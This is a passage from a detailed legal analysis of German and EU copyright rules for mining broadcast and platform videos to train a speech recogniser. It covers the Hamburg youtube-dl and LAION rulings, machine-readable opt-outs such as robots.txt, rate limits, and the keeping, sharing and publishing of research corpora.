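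The Higher Regional Court rejected the appeal on 21 November 2024. heise online's *Hamburg Higher Regional Court* reports that the judges considered the rolling cipher effective because an average user could not get past it without help. They considered it irrelevant that other programs can also download YouTube videos. They also thought that average users of youtube-dl act in bad faith, since they must realize from the several steps involved that they are circumventing a protection.

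Judging a measure by whether it stops the average user sets a low threshold for effectiveness. GFF has a point that a mechanism is weak if every browser receives what it needs to play the file. But § 95a(2) does not require strong protection, and hardly any measure would count as effective if it had to stop experts. The average-user standard is a reasonable compromise, although it gives platforms legal protection for a fairly modest technical obstacle.

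The finding on bad faith is harder to defend. JBB Rechtsanwälte's *Berufungsbegründung* (2023), Uberspace's appeal brief, points out that § 95d UrhG requires clearly visible labels on works with technical protection and that YouTube shows none. A user who sees no label may well conclude there is nothing to circumvent. This argument is of little help to the university group, however, because its researchers understand the technology much better than an average user and can read the judgment.

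Uberspace also argued that journalists and activists use such tools to preserve newsworthy videos before someone has them deleted. The judges considered other uses irrelevant if people mainly used the tool for circumvention. Researchers who defended the tool by pointing to its use for mining would probably get the same answer. The group should also be careful when it publishes its own code, because if its project page links to a program that circumvents protection, the university, as host, would be in a position similar to Uberspace's.

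The court did not grant leave for a further appeal. Uberspace could challenge that refusal before the Federal Court of Justice, but no later ruling in the case seems to have been published.

The judges were dealing with music labels and a hosting company, so they did not have to consider lawful access under § 60d. A university that circumvents YouTube's measure probably breaches § 95a, but its copies do not necessarily infringe copyright. One could argue that access remains lawful because YouTube lets anyone watch the video, so § 60d still covers the copy. On Szpunar's approach, the circumvention makes access unlawful and the exception no longer applies. His approach better fits a condition meant to make miners respect technical barriers. It also has more serious consequences, because the university could not lawfully keep the recordings or train on them.

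### The group's media library and video platform

The group has a strong case that its access to the 5,000 hours from the public broadcaster is lawful, as long as it takes programmes that anyone in Germany can watch. Uberspace's lawyers stated in 2023 that they knew of no technical protection measures in the media libraries of ARD, ZDF and ARTE. That was one party's view and the services may have changed since, so the group should check each one before it starts.

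A missing download button alone is not a protection measure. The Regional Court had reasoned that YouTube's users must notice the protection because they cannot save videos with a right-click, as they can on other sites. JBB Rechtsanwälte replied that they knew of no streaming service that allows this, including the public broadcasters' media libraries. Their objection is sound, because if the lack of a simple way to save a video were enough, nearly every stream would count as protected, even though § 95a(2) requires a technology that actually controls its use.

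§ 60d(6) UrhG still allows a rightholder such as the broadcaster to take the measures necessary to keep research copying from endangering the security and integrity of its networks and databases. If the broadcaster limits the number of requests, the group should slow its script down and not try to evade the limit. This is little trouble, because 5,000 hours of programmes spread over 30 days (720 hours) put about the same load on the server as seven people watching around the clock. The script should also record the address and date of each download, and whether the programme was openly available, because a defendant normally has to prove that the conditions of an exception were met.

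Lawful access to the 1,000 hours from the video platform is much less certain. If the platform is YouTube, the Hamburg decision means that the group should not use a tool that gets around the rolling cipher, even for videos that everyone can watch. Instead, it can ask the larger channels for their original files, which would also settle whether the uploader consents. It can also look for videos that their makers offer for download on their own sites, or ask the platform for research access. If these sources provide only 200 hours, it would be better to take the other 800 from the media library than to download them from the platform.

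## Can a broadcaster or platform forbid the mining?

A broadcaster can forbid mining under the general exception but not under the research exception. § 44b(3) UrhG allows general mining only if the rightholder has not reserved the use. The research exception in § 60d(1) adopts the definition of mining in § 44b(1) and the permission to copy in the first sentence of § 44b(2), but not the reservation rule in § 44b(3). According to heise online, the Hamburg appeal court reached the same conclusion in the LAION case.

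A reservation therefore matters little to the university group while it qualifies for the research exception. But if the company that lends the computing power decides to train and sell its own recogniser using the same 6,000 hours, it has to rely on § 44b, so it needs to know whether an effective reservation covers the programmes.

### Who can make a reservation, and when

Only a rightholder can make a reservation, but somebody else may declare it for them. In the LAION case the notice came from Kneschke's picture agency. The appeal court let him rely on it because, as CMS explain, a photographer who sells through a stock agency agrees to let the agency market the pictures on its own terms. According to the Dutch case note *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), the Regional Court had also considered a reservation by a licence holder valid.

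One effective reservation is enough to stop the company, because the company needs an exception for every right in the file. If the composer of the river documentary's music has reserved mining, the company cannot mine the file under the exception, even if the broadcaster has made no reservation.

Video platforms hold few rights in the clips they show, but the agency reasoning could still apply to them, since uploaders accept the platform's terms when they open an account. The comparison is imperfect because an agency sells licences on the photographer's behalf, whereas a platform may only want to keep its competitors away. A court would probably still accept the platform's notice, because uploaders would otherwise have to add their own machine-readable notices to pages whose code they cannot edit.

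The reservation must exist when the miner makes the copy. The agency's notice met this requirement because it had been online since at least 13 January 2021, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, and LAION downloaded the photograph in the second half of that year. If a broadcaster adds a reservation in March, a company's download from February remains lawful. The statute does not settle whether the company may copy the file to a new machine in April. § 44b covers each act of copying separately, so the broadcaster could argue that the reservation covers the April copy. The company could reply that a notice should not halt training that is already under way.

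CMS reports that the user has to prove that there was no reservation. The rightholder must first explain that a reservation existed and what form it took, which may include whether it was machine-readable. The company should therefore save the service's terms, its robots.txt file and the programme's page on the day of each download.

### What a machine must be able to read

Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive lets rightholders forbid mining if they reserve it expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content. Under recital 18, only machine-readable means are appropriate for content that is publicly available online, but these include metadata and a website's terms and conditions. § 44b(3) provides that a reservation for works available online is valid only if it is machine-readable. The German courts had to decide whether an ordinary sentence meets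 that condition when software can load it but might not be able to interpret it.

LG Hamburg thought a reservation written in ordinary language could be enough, though it did not have to decide the point. It noted that under the AI Act, providers are expected to identify reservations with state-of-the-art technologies, which include programs that can interpret ordinary language. The court also thought it would be inconsistent to let developers build ever better language models under the exception without expecting them to use such models to read reservations.

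The appeal court was stricter, holding that a machine must be able to interpret the notice as well as find it. Technology's Legal Edge traces this requirement to the German legislature's aim of letting automated mining run without human intervention. The agency's notice appeared in its terms of use and in the website's source code, so software could load it. But according to CMS, Kneschke had not shown that software could understand such text in the second half of 2021, and the judges pointed out that generative AI systems with this ability only appeared at the end of 2022. LAION's own software could match pictures with captions, but the judges did not accept this as proof that it could evaluate lengthy terms of use.

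Both Hamburg courts asked whether a machine could interpret the sentence, and they differed mainly on what machines could do in 2021. The same notice might therefore have been ineffective against LAION but be effective against a company that downloads a film today.

On 30 October 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in the publisher DPG Media's suit against Knowledge Exchange, whose news service HowardsHome reused publishers' RSS feeds. Gauci (2025), in *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code*, reports that the judges treated recital 18 as binding and required metadata, tags or other technical means to reserve rights. The recital supports this only in part, since it also lists terms and conditions. Gauci would require a machine-readable notice on the open web but accept a human-readable one where access is controlled. Accepting human-readable notices would help small rightholders, who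 often cannot program their own signals, but it is hard to reconcile with § 44b(3), which makes no exception for online works behind a login.

Szpunar's view is close to the Hamburg test. According to KIberblick, he would accept a reservation stated in the terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This remark, like his others on training, carries less weight than the rest of his opinion.

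The most sensible approach is to ask whether software can interpret the reservation. If a broadcaster writes "We reserve text and data mining under § 44b UrhG" in its terms, any current language model can interpret the sentence, and a company that develops AI would have trouble persuading a court that its own software could not. Vaguer wording is less reliable. A clause that forbids automated copying "except where the law permits it" is circular, because the law permits mining unless the rightholder has reserved it. Neither a program nor a careful lawyer could tell from that clause whether mining is reserved.

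The reason for requiring a machine-readable form also applies poorly to the company's project. LAION processed billions of images and could not have had people read every site's terms, whereas the company takes programmes from a handful of services, whose terms one employee could read in an afternoon. But § 44b(3) does not distinguish between the two situations, so even a small-scale miner can object that a notice is not machine-readable. The requirement does not apply to programmes that are not available online, such as an old documentary that a channel repeats only on air. For these, Recital 18 accepts a contract or a unilateral declaration.

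The Federal Court of Justice may clarify the requirement when it decides the pending LAION appeal.

### robots.txt and GEMA's imprint

The most common technical signal is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. It lists which parts of the site each named crawler may visit. KIberblick reports that Szpunar considers it a usual way to declare a reservation. He also expressly accepts Google-Extended, a name that websites can use in the file to keep their content out of Google's Gemini models.

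A robots.txt file, though, governs crawlers' visits rather than mining. The appeal court held that the agency's general ban on automated access covered LAION's download, even though the notice did not mention text and data mining. By the same reasoning, a robots.txt file that closes a whole media library to all crawlers reserves the right to mine the programmes in it, but a file that closes only the search page, perhaps to reduce the load on the server, does not.

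Many robots.txt files exclude only certain crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. The company's script has a different name, and a ban on one firm's crawler does not expressly forbid others to mine, some of whom may even have bought licences from the broadcaster. Since Article 4(3) requires an express reservation, the company has the better argument, though a cautious lawyer would still advise it to ask the broadcaster.

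A robots.txt file applies only to the host on which it is stored. A media library may show its pages on one host and deliver the video files from another. If only the first host has a robots.txt file, a script that requests the video files directly will not encounter the rule. The company should not rely on this gap if it collected the video addresses from pages that the broadcaster closed to crawlers.

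GEMA's notice in the Suno case was even further away from the recordings. LG München I (2026) lists as undisputed that GEMA had declared a reservation for its whole repertoire in the imprint of its own website. But Suno took the songs from YouTube, where no crawler would find that imprint. GEMA's success does not necessarily mean that such a notice is effective, because the order on training copies concerns the United States and the court's reason for excluding memorised works from § 44b does not depend on a reservation.

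If an imprint notice of this kind were enough, a miner would have to identify every song in every video and find out who manages the rights. GEMA had registered all six disputed pieces in its database of works, but a person needs a song's title to look it up, and the background music in a holiday video rarely comes with one. A notice that nobody can connect with the recording therefore hardly serves the purpose of § 44b(3).

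### What broadcasters and platforms declare

German television has no single policy on mining. ARD is an association of regional broadcasters, each responsible for its own programmes, while ZDF and the private groups run their own services. A reservation by one broadcaster does not automatically cover another's programmes, even if both appear in the same media library. The company therefore has to check the imprint and terms of both the broadcaster that made the programme and the service that shows it.

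YouTube's terms for European users forbid access by automated means such as scrapers, with exceptions for search engines that follow robots.txt, for anyone with YouTube's written permission, and for access that the applicable law permits. The last exception is circular in the way described above. For a university, it fits well with § 60d, which permits the copying even if YouTube has reserved its rights. A company could argue that the clause reserves nothing because it gives way to § 44b, and YouTube could reply that the ban is plainly meant to stop scraping. The requirement that a reservation be express favours the company, but the argument is too uncertain to rely on when building a product.

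In December 2024 YouTube also introduced a setting, off by default, that lets creators allow outside companies to train AI models on their videos. A creator who switches it on gives permission, so a company that YouTube includes in the programme needs no exception for that creator's own rights. It is less clear what an untouched setting means, but it is poor evidence that creators *expressly* reserved any rights, since many have probably never seen it.

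Some uploaders publish their videos under a Creative Commons licence, which permits copying. The company then does not need § 44b for the uploader's rights, as long as it follows the licence conditions. The platform cannot withdraw the uploader's permission by posting a notice.

### The search for a common signal

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would follow a shared robots.txt signal for AI training. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that it comes from a draft by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, submitted the same day to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The signal uses the familiar commands under a new name. A broadcaster that wanted to exclude everything except its press material could write:

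```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

Existing rules do not count as this signal. Even a rule for all crawlers does not count, because the asterisk it uses in place of a name does not match the new name. A broadcaster that closed its whole site to crawlers years ago still has to add these lines for the companies to recognise the signal. Its older rule may still be a valid reservation in a German court, because the companies' agreement does not define what § 44b(3) requires.

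None of the three companies had begun following the signal when Sasson wrote on 1 November. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to do so in the coming months and describes the effort as voluntary. The same lines will have different effects at different companies. At Google, they will cover both training and the live retrieval of pages for Gemini's answers, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out, so sites that rely on them will have to switch.

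The signal is also narrower than § 44b. OpenAI describes it as a preference about "foundational generative AI training", which does not include training a recogniser that only transcribes German speech. The company training the recogniser could argue that a broadcaster using only this signal has not reserved its programmes against other kinds of mining. A broadcaster that wants to exclude the company should therefore add a statement that covers all text and data mining.

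Other signals listed in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* include the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) and TDM·AI, both designed specifically for Article 4(3), and broader systems such as C2PA and IPTC PLUS. TDMRep lets a website attach a yes-or-no value for mining to its pages or files. C2PA attaches signed information to the media file, so the notice can in principle travel with a video from site to site, but it is often lost when somebody converts the video or uploads it again.

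The European Commission is trying to agree a list of such protocols. It planned to compile the list from a 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office and a consultation of interested parties (Open Future, 2026). The list is for providers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission intends to review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Providers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice already promise to follow robots.txt. The company's small recogniser probably falls outside these duties, but a court would find it hard to call a protocol not machine-readable once the Commission had put it on the list.

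Progress has been slow. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, reports that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June and that the Commission postponed the second. He thinks none of the seven options under discussion is suitable, and argues that information attached to files is easy to alter, often disappears and does not reliably identify the owner. He writes for a blog of the technology industry, which has an interest in keeping opt-outs few and simple, but his point about files is convincing for video because platforms convert almost all uploads.

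A central registry would avoid the problem of lost metadata. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes a year-long feasibility study for the Commission on a register that would supplement the existing methods, leaving rightholders to choose which to use. The register would identify works by a digital fingerprint calculated from their content. Pinsent Masons report that such technology can recognise content even after someone has renamed or reformatted it. GEMA could then register "Atemlos" once, and a miner's software could find the reservation wherever the song appears. However, the software normally needs the recording to calculate the fingerprint, so it would have to make a copy before it could check for a reservation. Lawmakers would need to permit a short-lived copy for the check, or have platforms supply the fingerprints.

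The law may also change. The Commission consulted more widely on copyright from 29 September to 3 November 2026, and Europeana Foundation's *Copyright office hours* (2026) says this might lead to a reform. In its submission, Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard and that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. It proposes a common standard and an EU registry.

### When terms of use become a contract

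A ban in a website's terms may be a reservation, which everyone has to observe under § 44b, or part of a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Under German law, opening a web page does not normally create a contract, because both sides have to agree and a person who presses play in an open media library has not agreed to anything. A sentence saying that visitors accept the terms by using the site does not change this, because the operator cannot decide alone what a visitor's conduct means.

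Users normally have to accept a platform's terms when they register an account. Ryanair similarly required visitors to its website to accept its terms by ticking a box. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the owner of a database protected by neither copyright nor the database right may still restrict its use by contract. A contract can therefore forbid something that copyright law allows.

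A contractual ban on mining is an obstacle for the company even if it fails as a reservation of rights. Suppose a streaming service forbids mining only in terms that users see when they register, and not on its crawlable pages. If the company registers and then mines the films, the service can close the company's account and claim damages for breach of contract. A film's composer could not sue for breach because he or she is not a party to that contract. The company might challenge the clause as an unfair standard term, but the challenge would probably fail because EU lawmakers left Article 4 out of the rule against restrictive contracts.

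That rule protects the university. Article 7(1) of the Directive covers any contractual provision contrary to Article 3, whoever wrote it. The German version, § 60g(1) UrhG, seems to leave a gap for video platforms because it restrains only rightholders, and platforms are not the rightholders of most clips. But German courts should read it in the same way as the Directive. The university can therefore accept a platform's terms to open an account and still mine the videos it may lawfully access.

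A contract term can inconvenience researchers without being contrary to Article 3. A ban on sharing passwords or a limit of one request per second remains binding because it still allows research mining.

If a broadcaster declares no reservation, the company may mine its programmes, but the lack of a reservation does not license any other use. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles implicitly license a chatbot to reuse them. Likewise, a broadcaster that lets everyone watch a documentary has not agreed to let the company show clips from it in an advertisement.

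### Limits on the script

Under the research exception, a rightholder cannot forbid the copying, but a broadcaster may still refuse some automated requests. § 60d(6) allows security measures, and Recital 16 of the Directive gives checks of users' IP addresses and logins as examples. Under Article 3(3), such measures must not go beyond what is necessary.

Rate limits are easy to justify on this basis. If a media library delivers its streams in six-second segments, downloading 5,000 hours takes 3 million requests. That is about 1.2 requests per second over 30 days, enough to trigger some automatic defences, but only 0.4 per second over 90 days. A limit that makes the university group take 90 days protects the server and hardly harms the research. But if the broadcaster allowed one programme a day, 5,000 hour-long programmes would take almost 14 years. A court should treat such a limit as a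 disguised ban, because it is far stricter than protecting the server requires.

The group may disregard a rights reservation in robots.txt, but should still follow instructions there that protect the server, such as a minimum delay between requests. If the broadcaster blocks the university's IP address, the group should not switch to another. It should write to the operator, explain the project and offer to run the script at night. § 60d(6) sets out no procedure for challenging an excessive block. If the block is also a technical protection measure, the university can use its claim under § 95b.

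The company has a much weaker position. § 44b contains no equivalent of Article 3(3), so a broadcaster can refuse the company's requests without giving a security reason. The company could also try § 95b, but only if the broadcaster has not reserved mining. A broadcaster can therefore keep the company out with one clear reservation, at least for future downloads.

### The university and the company

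| What the broadcaster or platform does | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Declares nothing | May copy | May copy, unless another rightholder has reserved the use |
| Clearly reserves mining in its terms | May copy | Probably may not copy today |
| Closes the media library to all crawlers in robots.txt | May copy, at a pace the server can handle | Should not copy |
| Excludes only GPTBot | May copy | Probably may copy |
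| Uses only the shared AI-training signal | May copy | Unclear for a speech recogniser |
| Forbids mining in terms accepted at registration | May copy | Breaches the contract if it copies |
| Limits requests to protect its servers | Must respect the limit | Must respect the limit |

The university may download the 5,000 hours from the media library however the broadcaster has reserved mining. The platform's terms and robots.txt file do not prevent the university from using the other 1,000 hours either, although technical protection might. The university should still record any reservations it finds, because if it ever had to rely on § 44b instead, it would need to know which programmes it could keep.

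For the company, the answer depends on the source. Suppose its 5,000 hours come in equal parts from five broadcasters. Two clearly reserve mining in their terms, one bars all crawlers from its media library, one bars only GPTBot, and one declares no reservation. The company should license the 3,000 hours from the first three or leave them out. It has a good case for mining the 1,000 hours from the broadcaster that bars only GPTBot, and a better one for the 1,000 hours from the broadcaster that declares no reservation. Even in those 2,000 hours, a record company may have reserved mining of a song played over the credits, so the company would be wise to cut any music it does not need for speech recognition before it builds its training set. Cutting the music reduces the risk from later copies but does not make an unlawful download lawful.

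The company should leave out the 1,000 hours from the platform unless the creators give permission. The legal effect of the platform's terms is uncertain, and the company would also have to deal with the platform's technical protection and unknown rightholders. Asking a few hundred creators for their original files would take longer than scraping the videos, but the company could then sell its recogniser without depending on how a court interprets a robots.txt file.

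## How long may copies be kept, and who may receive them?

When the script finishes, the university holds thousands of hours of programmes that it copied without permission. Under § 60d(5) UrhG, it may keep them for as long as it needs them for research or for checking results. A company that relies on § 44b must delete its copies as soon as it no longer needs them for mining. Other laboratories will probably ask for the recordings, but the rules on sharing are much stricter than those on storage.

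### Keeping the recordings

A company that trains a recogniser in March and has planned another training run in May is allowed to keep its recordings until then. It must delete them after the last run, even if a customer might later question its error rates, because § 44b(2), unlike § 60d(5), has no provision for keeping copies to check results.

Universities were once in a similar position. The earlier § 60d required researchers to delete their corpus but let them give it to a library or archive for safekeeping, according to the table of contents of *Bibliothekserlaubnisse im Urheberrecht*. The current version lets research organisations keep the copies themselves and no longer mentions handing them over.

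The law sets no maximum period. Raue describes Article 3 of the DSM Directive as allowing research bodies to keep their sources permanently. Stieper (2025) is stricter in *Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Text- und Data-Mining, insbesondere für das KI-Training*, citing recital 15, which refers to keeping copies only in "certain cases". The German wording depends on need, so researchers may keep a recording for many years if they can name the research or check that still requires it. Under German rules of good research practice, researchers are normally expected to keep the data behind a publication for ten years, which is a good argument for keeping at least the recordings that a published result depends on.

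The right to keep copies under § 60d(5) covers research organisations and heritage institutions but not individuals researching on their own account. A retired phonetician who collects dialect recordings, for example, has no express right to keep them after the analysis and would be safer deleting them.

§ 60d(5) requires "appropriate security measures to prevent unauthorised use", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, but does not list any. For the university group, sensible measures would be encrypted disks, a personal account for each project member, a log of who copies files, and no public links. The group must also consider the company that lends it computing power. DFN (2026), the association behind Germany's research network, reports a data protection case about a music streaming service whose contractor announced that it would delete customers' data but kept it. About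 three years later, hackers offered the data for sale. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice held that the service should have pressed the contractor to delete the data instead of relying on the contract alone. Copyright law has no such ruling, but the university would be wise to get written confirmation when the company deletes the recordings.

Suppose a linguist at the same university wants to use the corpus to study how presenters' accents have changed. Article 3(2) of the Directive allows storage for scientific research in general and does not tie it to the original project. But Stieper argues that copying must relate to a concrete mining project, and he rejects building collections for unspecified future research. The linguist's study satisfies both views if it is already planned when the first project ends. A note that the recordings "may be useful to colleagues" would not be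 enough for Stieper, and a court might well agree with him.

A licence for a paid film archive may require the university to delete all its copies when its subscription ends. § 60g(1) should also prevent the rightholder from enforcing that term against copies the university still needs under § 60d(5).

### Sharing complete recordings

§ 60d(4) allows the university to make its copies available to other people on four conditions:

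1. The university made the copies lawfully under § 60d(1).
2. It is pursuing non-commercial purposes.
3. The recipients are a specifically delimited circle of people doing joint research, or individual outsiders who check the quality of the research.
4. Access ends when the joint research or the check is finished.

The first condition rules out a laboratory that collects recordings only to supply others. LG Hamburg's reasoning in the LAION case might seem to allow this, because the court accepted creating a dataset for other people's research as research in itself. Stieper considers that view hard to reconcile with Article 3(1), which covers copies that an institution makes to carry out mining. He adds that if LAION could rely on § 60d at all, it was only because its finished dataset contained no works. His objection is convincing for a corpus of complete programmes, since otherwise any university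 could become a free supplier of television archives.

Under the second condition, some bodies may make copies but not share them. For example, an institute that qualifies only because it reinvests all its profits cannot rely on § 60d(4) to share copies for a commercial project.

The Directive contains no right to share, because Article 3 is an exception to the reproduction right and its second paragraph covers only storage. According to Stieper, the German rule rests on the optional research exception in Article 5(3)(a) of the InfoSoc Directive, so a partner's country may have no equivalent. This basis also explains why sharing must be non-commercial and why § 63(2) UrhG requires the university to name the source, including the author, unless this is impossible. The group should therefore attach a list of titles, broadcasters, dates and credited authors to the shared corpus. It does not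 have to name sources for its own copies under § 60d(1).

A small team may not need § 60d(4). iRights.Law's *Audiovisuelle Materialien in Forschung und Lehre* (2023), a legal opinion on film in universities, explains that a project group with fixed members is not a "public". Under German law, this depends on whether a personal relationship connects the members, while the Court of Justice of the EU asks whether the audience is indeterminate and fairly large. But sending a file to a partner also creates a copy on the partner's disk, and the reproduction right applies however small the audience is. The partner university can make that copy under § 60d(1) if it qualifies and the copy serves the joint project. Letting the partners work on the group's own server is simpler because they need fewer copies.

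It is less clear whether the partners may receive the raw video files. The earlier § 60d, which HTW Berlin reproduces in English, allowed researchers to share "the corpus". According to Stieper, the official explanation of that version excluded sending source material to others so that they could turn it into a corpus. The current text covers all "reproductions" made under § 60d(1), which seems to include raw files. But the legislature said it wanted to continue the old rule, so the cautious course is to share the segmented and checked recordings and keep the original downloads at the university.

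### Who belongs to the circle?

Researchers at partner universities clearly belong to the group that may receive copies if the project agreement names them or their institutions and describes the joint work. People who join later can belong too. For example, a doctoral student hired in the second year may get an account once the project adds her to its list, because the project still decides who takes part.

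The obvious example of individual outsiders is a journal's peer reviewers, who may listen to the recordings behind a disputed error rate but may not keep them for their own work. According to Stieper, such checks take place before the research ends or immediately afterwards. A critic who writes four years later is therefore a harder case, although § 60d(4) sets no deadline and errors often come to light late. If the critic wants to check one specific result, the group has a good argument for granting temporary access.

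Speech researchers also organise challenges, in which teams train recognisers on the same data and compare their error rates. If any team can register, the participants are not a delimited circle and are not doing joint research with the organisers. The group could instead ask teams to submit their programs, which it would run on its own server. The university would then make all the copies itself, for its own study of which methods work best.

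A download page that asks users to register and promise to do only research has the same defect, because everyone who fills in the form gets the recordings. Stieper says explicitly that the corpus may not go to the scientific community at large, even for follow-up research. Approving each applicant by hand would not help unless those approved joined the project.

An outside library or film archive can still help build the corpus. In Stieper's view, it may digitise newsreels for the group if it acts as an extension of the research organisation and follows the organisation's instructions for a specific project. He recommends a contract that sets out the purpose, extent and duration of the use. The archive may not keep the finished corpus to supply other customers.

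### Passing on extracts under § 60c

The university can also share extracts under § 60c UrhG. It permits anyone to pass on up to 15 per cent of a work for non-commercial research, again to a delimited circle or to individuals who check the quality of research. Members of the circle may use the extract for their own research, whereas § 60d(4) requires joint research. A colleague in another city could therefore receive extracts for a separate study of intonation. § 60c also permits people to copy up to 75 per cent of a work for their own research.

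For a 90-minute film, the part that the university may pass on is

$$0.15 \times 90 = 13.5 \text{ minutes.}$$

| Work | May be passed on | May be copied for one's own research |
|---|---|---|
| 90-minute film | 13.5 minutes | 67.5 minutes |
| One-hour documentary | 9 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Ten-minute clip | 1.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Three-minute clip | Probably all of it | Probably all of it |

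The last row follows from § 60c(3), which allows full use of "small-scale works". The statute gives no limit in minutes, but universities commonly treat films and pieces of music of up to five minutes as small. This also helps when a longer extract contains more than 15 per cent of a short song, which would otherwise exceed the limit. Works that are no longer commercially available may also be used in full.

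Nine minutes from each of 5,000 one-hour programmes would make 750 hours, enough for a substantial test collection. But the group could not use extracts to pass on whole programmes. Seven different extracts of 15 per cent would add up to 105 per cent, and a court would surely count them together if the recipients combined them. The group also cannot rely on § 60c instead of § 60d when it first downloads the programmes, because, as Stieper notes, building a corpus normally requires complete copies.

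### Which uses cost money?

The university pays nothing to copy programmes for mining, because § 60h(2) no. 3 exempts copies made under § 60d(1). The exemption does not mention sharing. If the university makes recordings available to a public under § 60d(4), or uses extracts under § 60c, authors are entitled to equitable remuneration under § 60h(1).

The group will not have to pay each filmmaker. For copies under § 60c, the law refers to the levies in §§ 54 to 54c, which are paid mainly by manufacturers and importers of devices and storage media. For making works available, only a collecting society may claim the money, and it claims from the university, not the employee who shared the file. A flat rate or a calculation from a representative sample is enough to set the amount. The remuneration rule in § 60h does not apply to mining under § 44b, so the company owes no remuneration for its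 mining.

### The cost to reproducibility

Suppose the group reports that training on regional programmes halves errors in dialect recognition. A laboratory outside the project that wants to repeat the training can get the code and a list of links, but has to download the programmes itself. If a tenth of the remaining programmes disappeared from the media library each month, about 28 per cent would be left after a year, or 1,400 of the original 5,000 hours. If the laboratory then got a worse result, it could not easily tell whether the method or the smaller corpus had caused it.

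*Text und Data Mining*, a legal opinion on digital humanities research, treats sharing corpora, at least in extracts, as a central question for good research practice. Extracts under § 60c would let outsiders check whether the group's transcripts are accurate. They would be much less useful for repeating the training, since the other laboratory would have only 15 per cent of the material.

The university could also let visitors analyse the corpus in a closed room. § 60e(4) allows libraries to show works from their holdings at terminals on their premises, and users may copy up to 10 per cent of a work per session. Stieper doubts that a corpus kept under § 60d(5) counts as part of a library's holdings under this provision. Even if it does, the terminal helps only with analyses that need no further copying, which rules out training a recogniser. For now, the best arrangement is probably to keep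 the full recordings at the university, give reviewers temporary access, and publish as much derived data as the law allows.

### The draft Research Data Act

The German research ministry's draft Research Data Act (*Forschungsdatengesetz*), dated 22 December 2025, would do little about this. According to DFN, it would create a centre for microdata at the Federal Statistical Office, through which researchers at accredited institutions could apply for access to public data. Their project would have to serve the public interest and require the data, and they would work remotely in a secure environment or on site.

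The draft contains a closed list of data, mainly from registers, official statistics, research data centres and pension insurers. Holders could also volunteer other data, but a broadcaster would have no duty to offer its programmes. DFN describes changes to the laws on statistics but none to the UrhG, so the limits in § 60d(4) would not change. VDB (2026), an association of librarians, criticises the narrow list and wants the law to include cultural data, such as text, image, audio and video held by heritage institutions. Even with that addition, lawmakers would have to settle how the new access relates to copyright, because the draft lets data holders refuse a transfer that a statute or contract forbids.

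The ministry began consulting associations on 15 January 2026, according to RfII (2026), an advisory council on research infrastructure. At the end of April, the government had not yet prepared its own bill. On 21 July, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's *Erarbeitung eines Forschungsdatengesetzes* (2026), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register, still referred to a draft.

Changes to the sharing rules are more likely to come from EU copyright reform. FIZ Karlsruhe (2026), a research infrastructure institute, took part in a European Commission consultation that also asked how copyright should meet the needs of research.

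### What the group should do with its video files

At three megabits per second, 6,000 hours of video take up about 8 terabytes, almost twelve times as much as the sound alone. The group should delete the images once software has extracted the sound and read any names from the screen, except where somebody still has to check a name. An approved project to train a lip-reading system, with a start date, would justify keeping the other images, but a vague idea of doing so one day does not.

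The group can also delete clips that fail the subtitle comparison, once it has recorded their scores. It would be reasonable to keep a random sample so that reviewers can check whether the filter rejected the right clips. The group needs the remaining sound files for training and later for verification. It can store one protected master copy and delete the working copies on the company's machines after the last training run.

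German partners can use the corpus through personal accounts that expire when the joint project ends. Partners in other EU countries should wait until the group has checked the law that applies to them. After the project, one member of staff should review the master copy each year and record why the university still needs it. If nobody can name a study or published result that depends on a recording, the university should delete that recording.

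## What may be published from the mined videos?

The university group wants to publish a dataset and its trained speech recogniser. The mining exceptions do not cover publication, so the group can publish an output only if it contains no protected material, or if permission or another exception covers it.

According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the appeal judges treated the publication of the LAION dataset, which contained no images, as research. The ruling therefore does not help a group that wants to publish recordings, and it is under appeal.

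Digital humanities scholars in Germany have worked on the same problem with novels and newspapers. They publish "derived text formats", versions of a text that software can still analyse but that no longer contain anything protected. Iacino, Kamocki and colleagues (2024), in *Legal status of Derived Text Formats*, set three conditions for free publication. The format must contain no original expression from the source, nobody must be able to reconstruct the source with trivial effort, and the author's creative individuality must not be recognisable.

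For video, the group must meet a fourth condition and make sure that no recognisable piece of the recording remains, because the related rights in a recording do not depend on originality.

### Counts, labels and descriptions

The group can safely publish how often each word occurs in a programme, which language people speak in it and how well the subtitles match the sound, because these are facts about the programme. The labels the researchers add are their own work, and the university can license them as it likes.

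Word counts become risky to publish if they cover very short intervals. A narrator who speaks 150 words a minute says two or three words a second, so second-by-second counts, listed in order, are practically a transcript. Counts for a whole programme avoid this problem.

Titles, dates and broadcasters' names are also safe. Iacino and colleagues point out that if making the source recognisable infringed copyright, every library catalogue would infringe it. The broadcaster's programme descriptions, however, may be protected texts. Republishing them for much of a media library could also infringe the database right, since the mining exceptions to that right cover copying but not publication. The group should write its own short descriptions, which may repeat the facts of a programme but not its distinctive wording.

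### Links with time codes

If a research group publishes a table of web addresses with the start and end time of each clip, another laboratory can rebuild the corpus without receiving any video from the group. That laboratory needs its own legal basis for downloading the videos. The legal question for the group is whether its links fall under the right of communication to the public, which includes making a programme available to the public.

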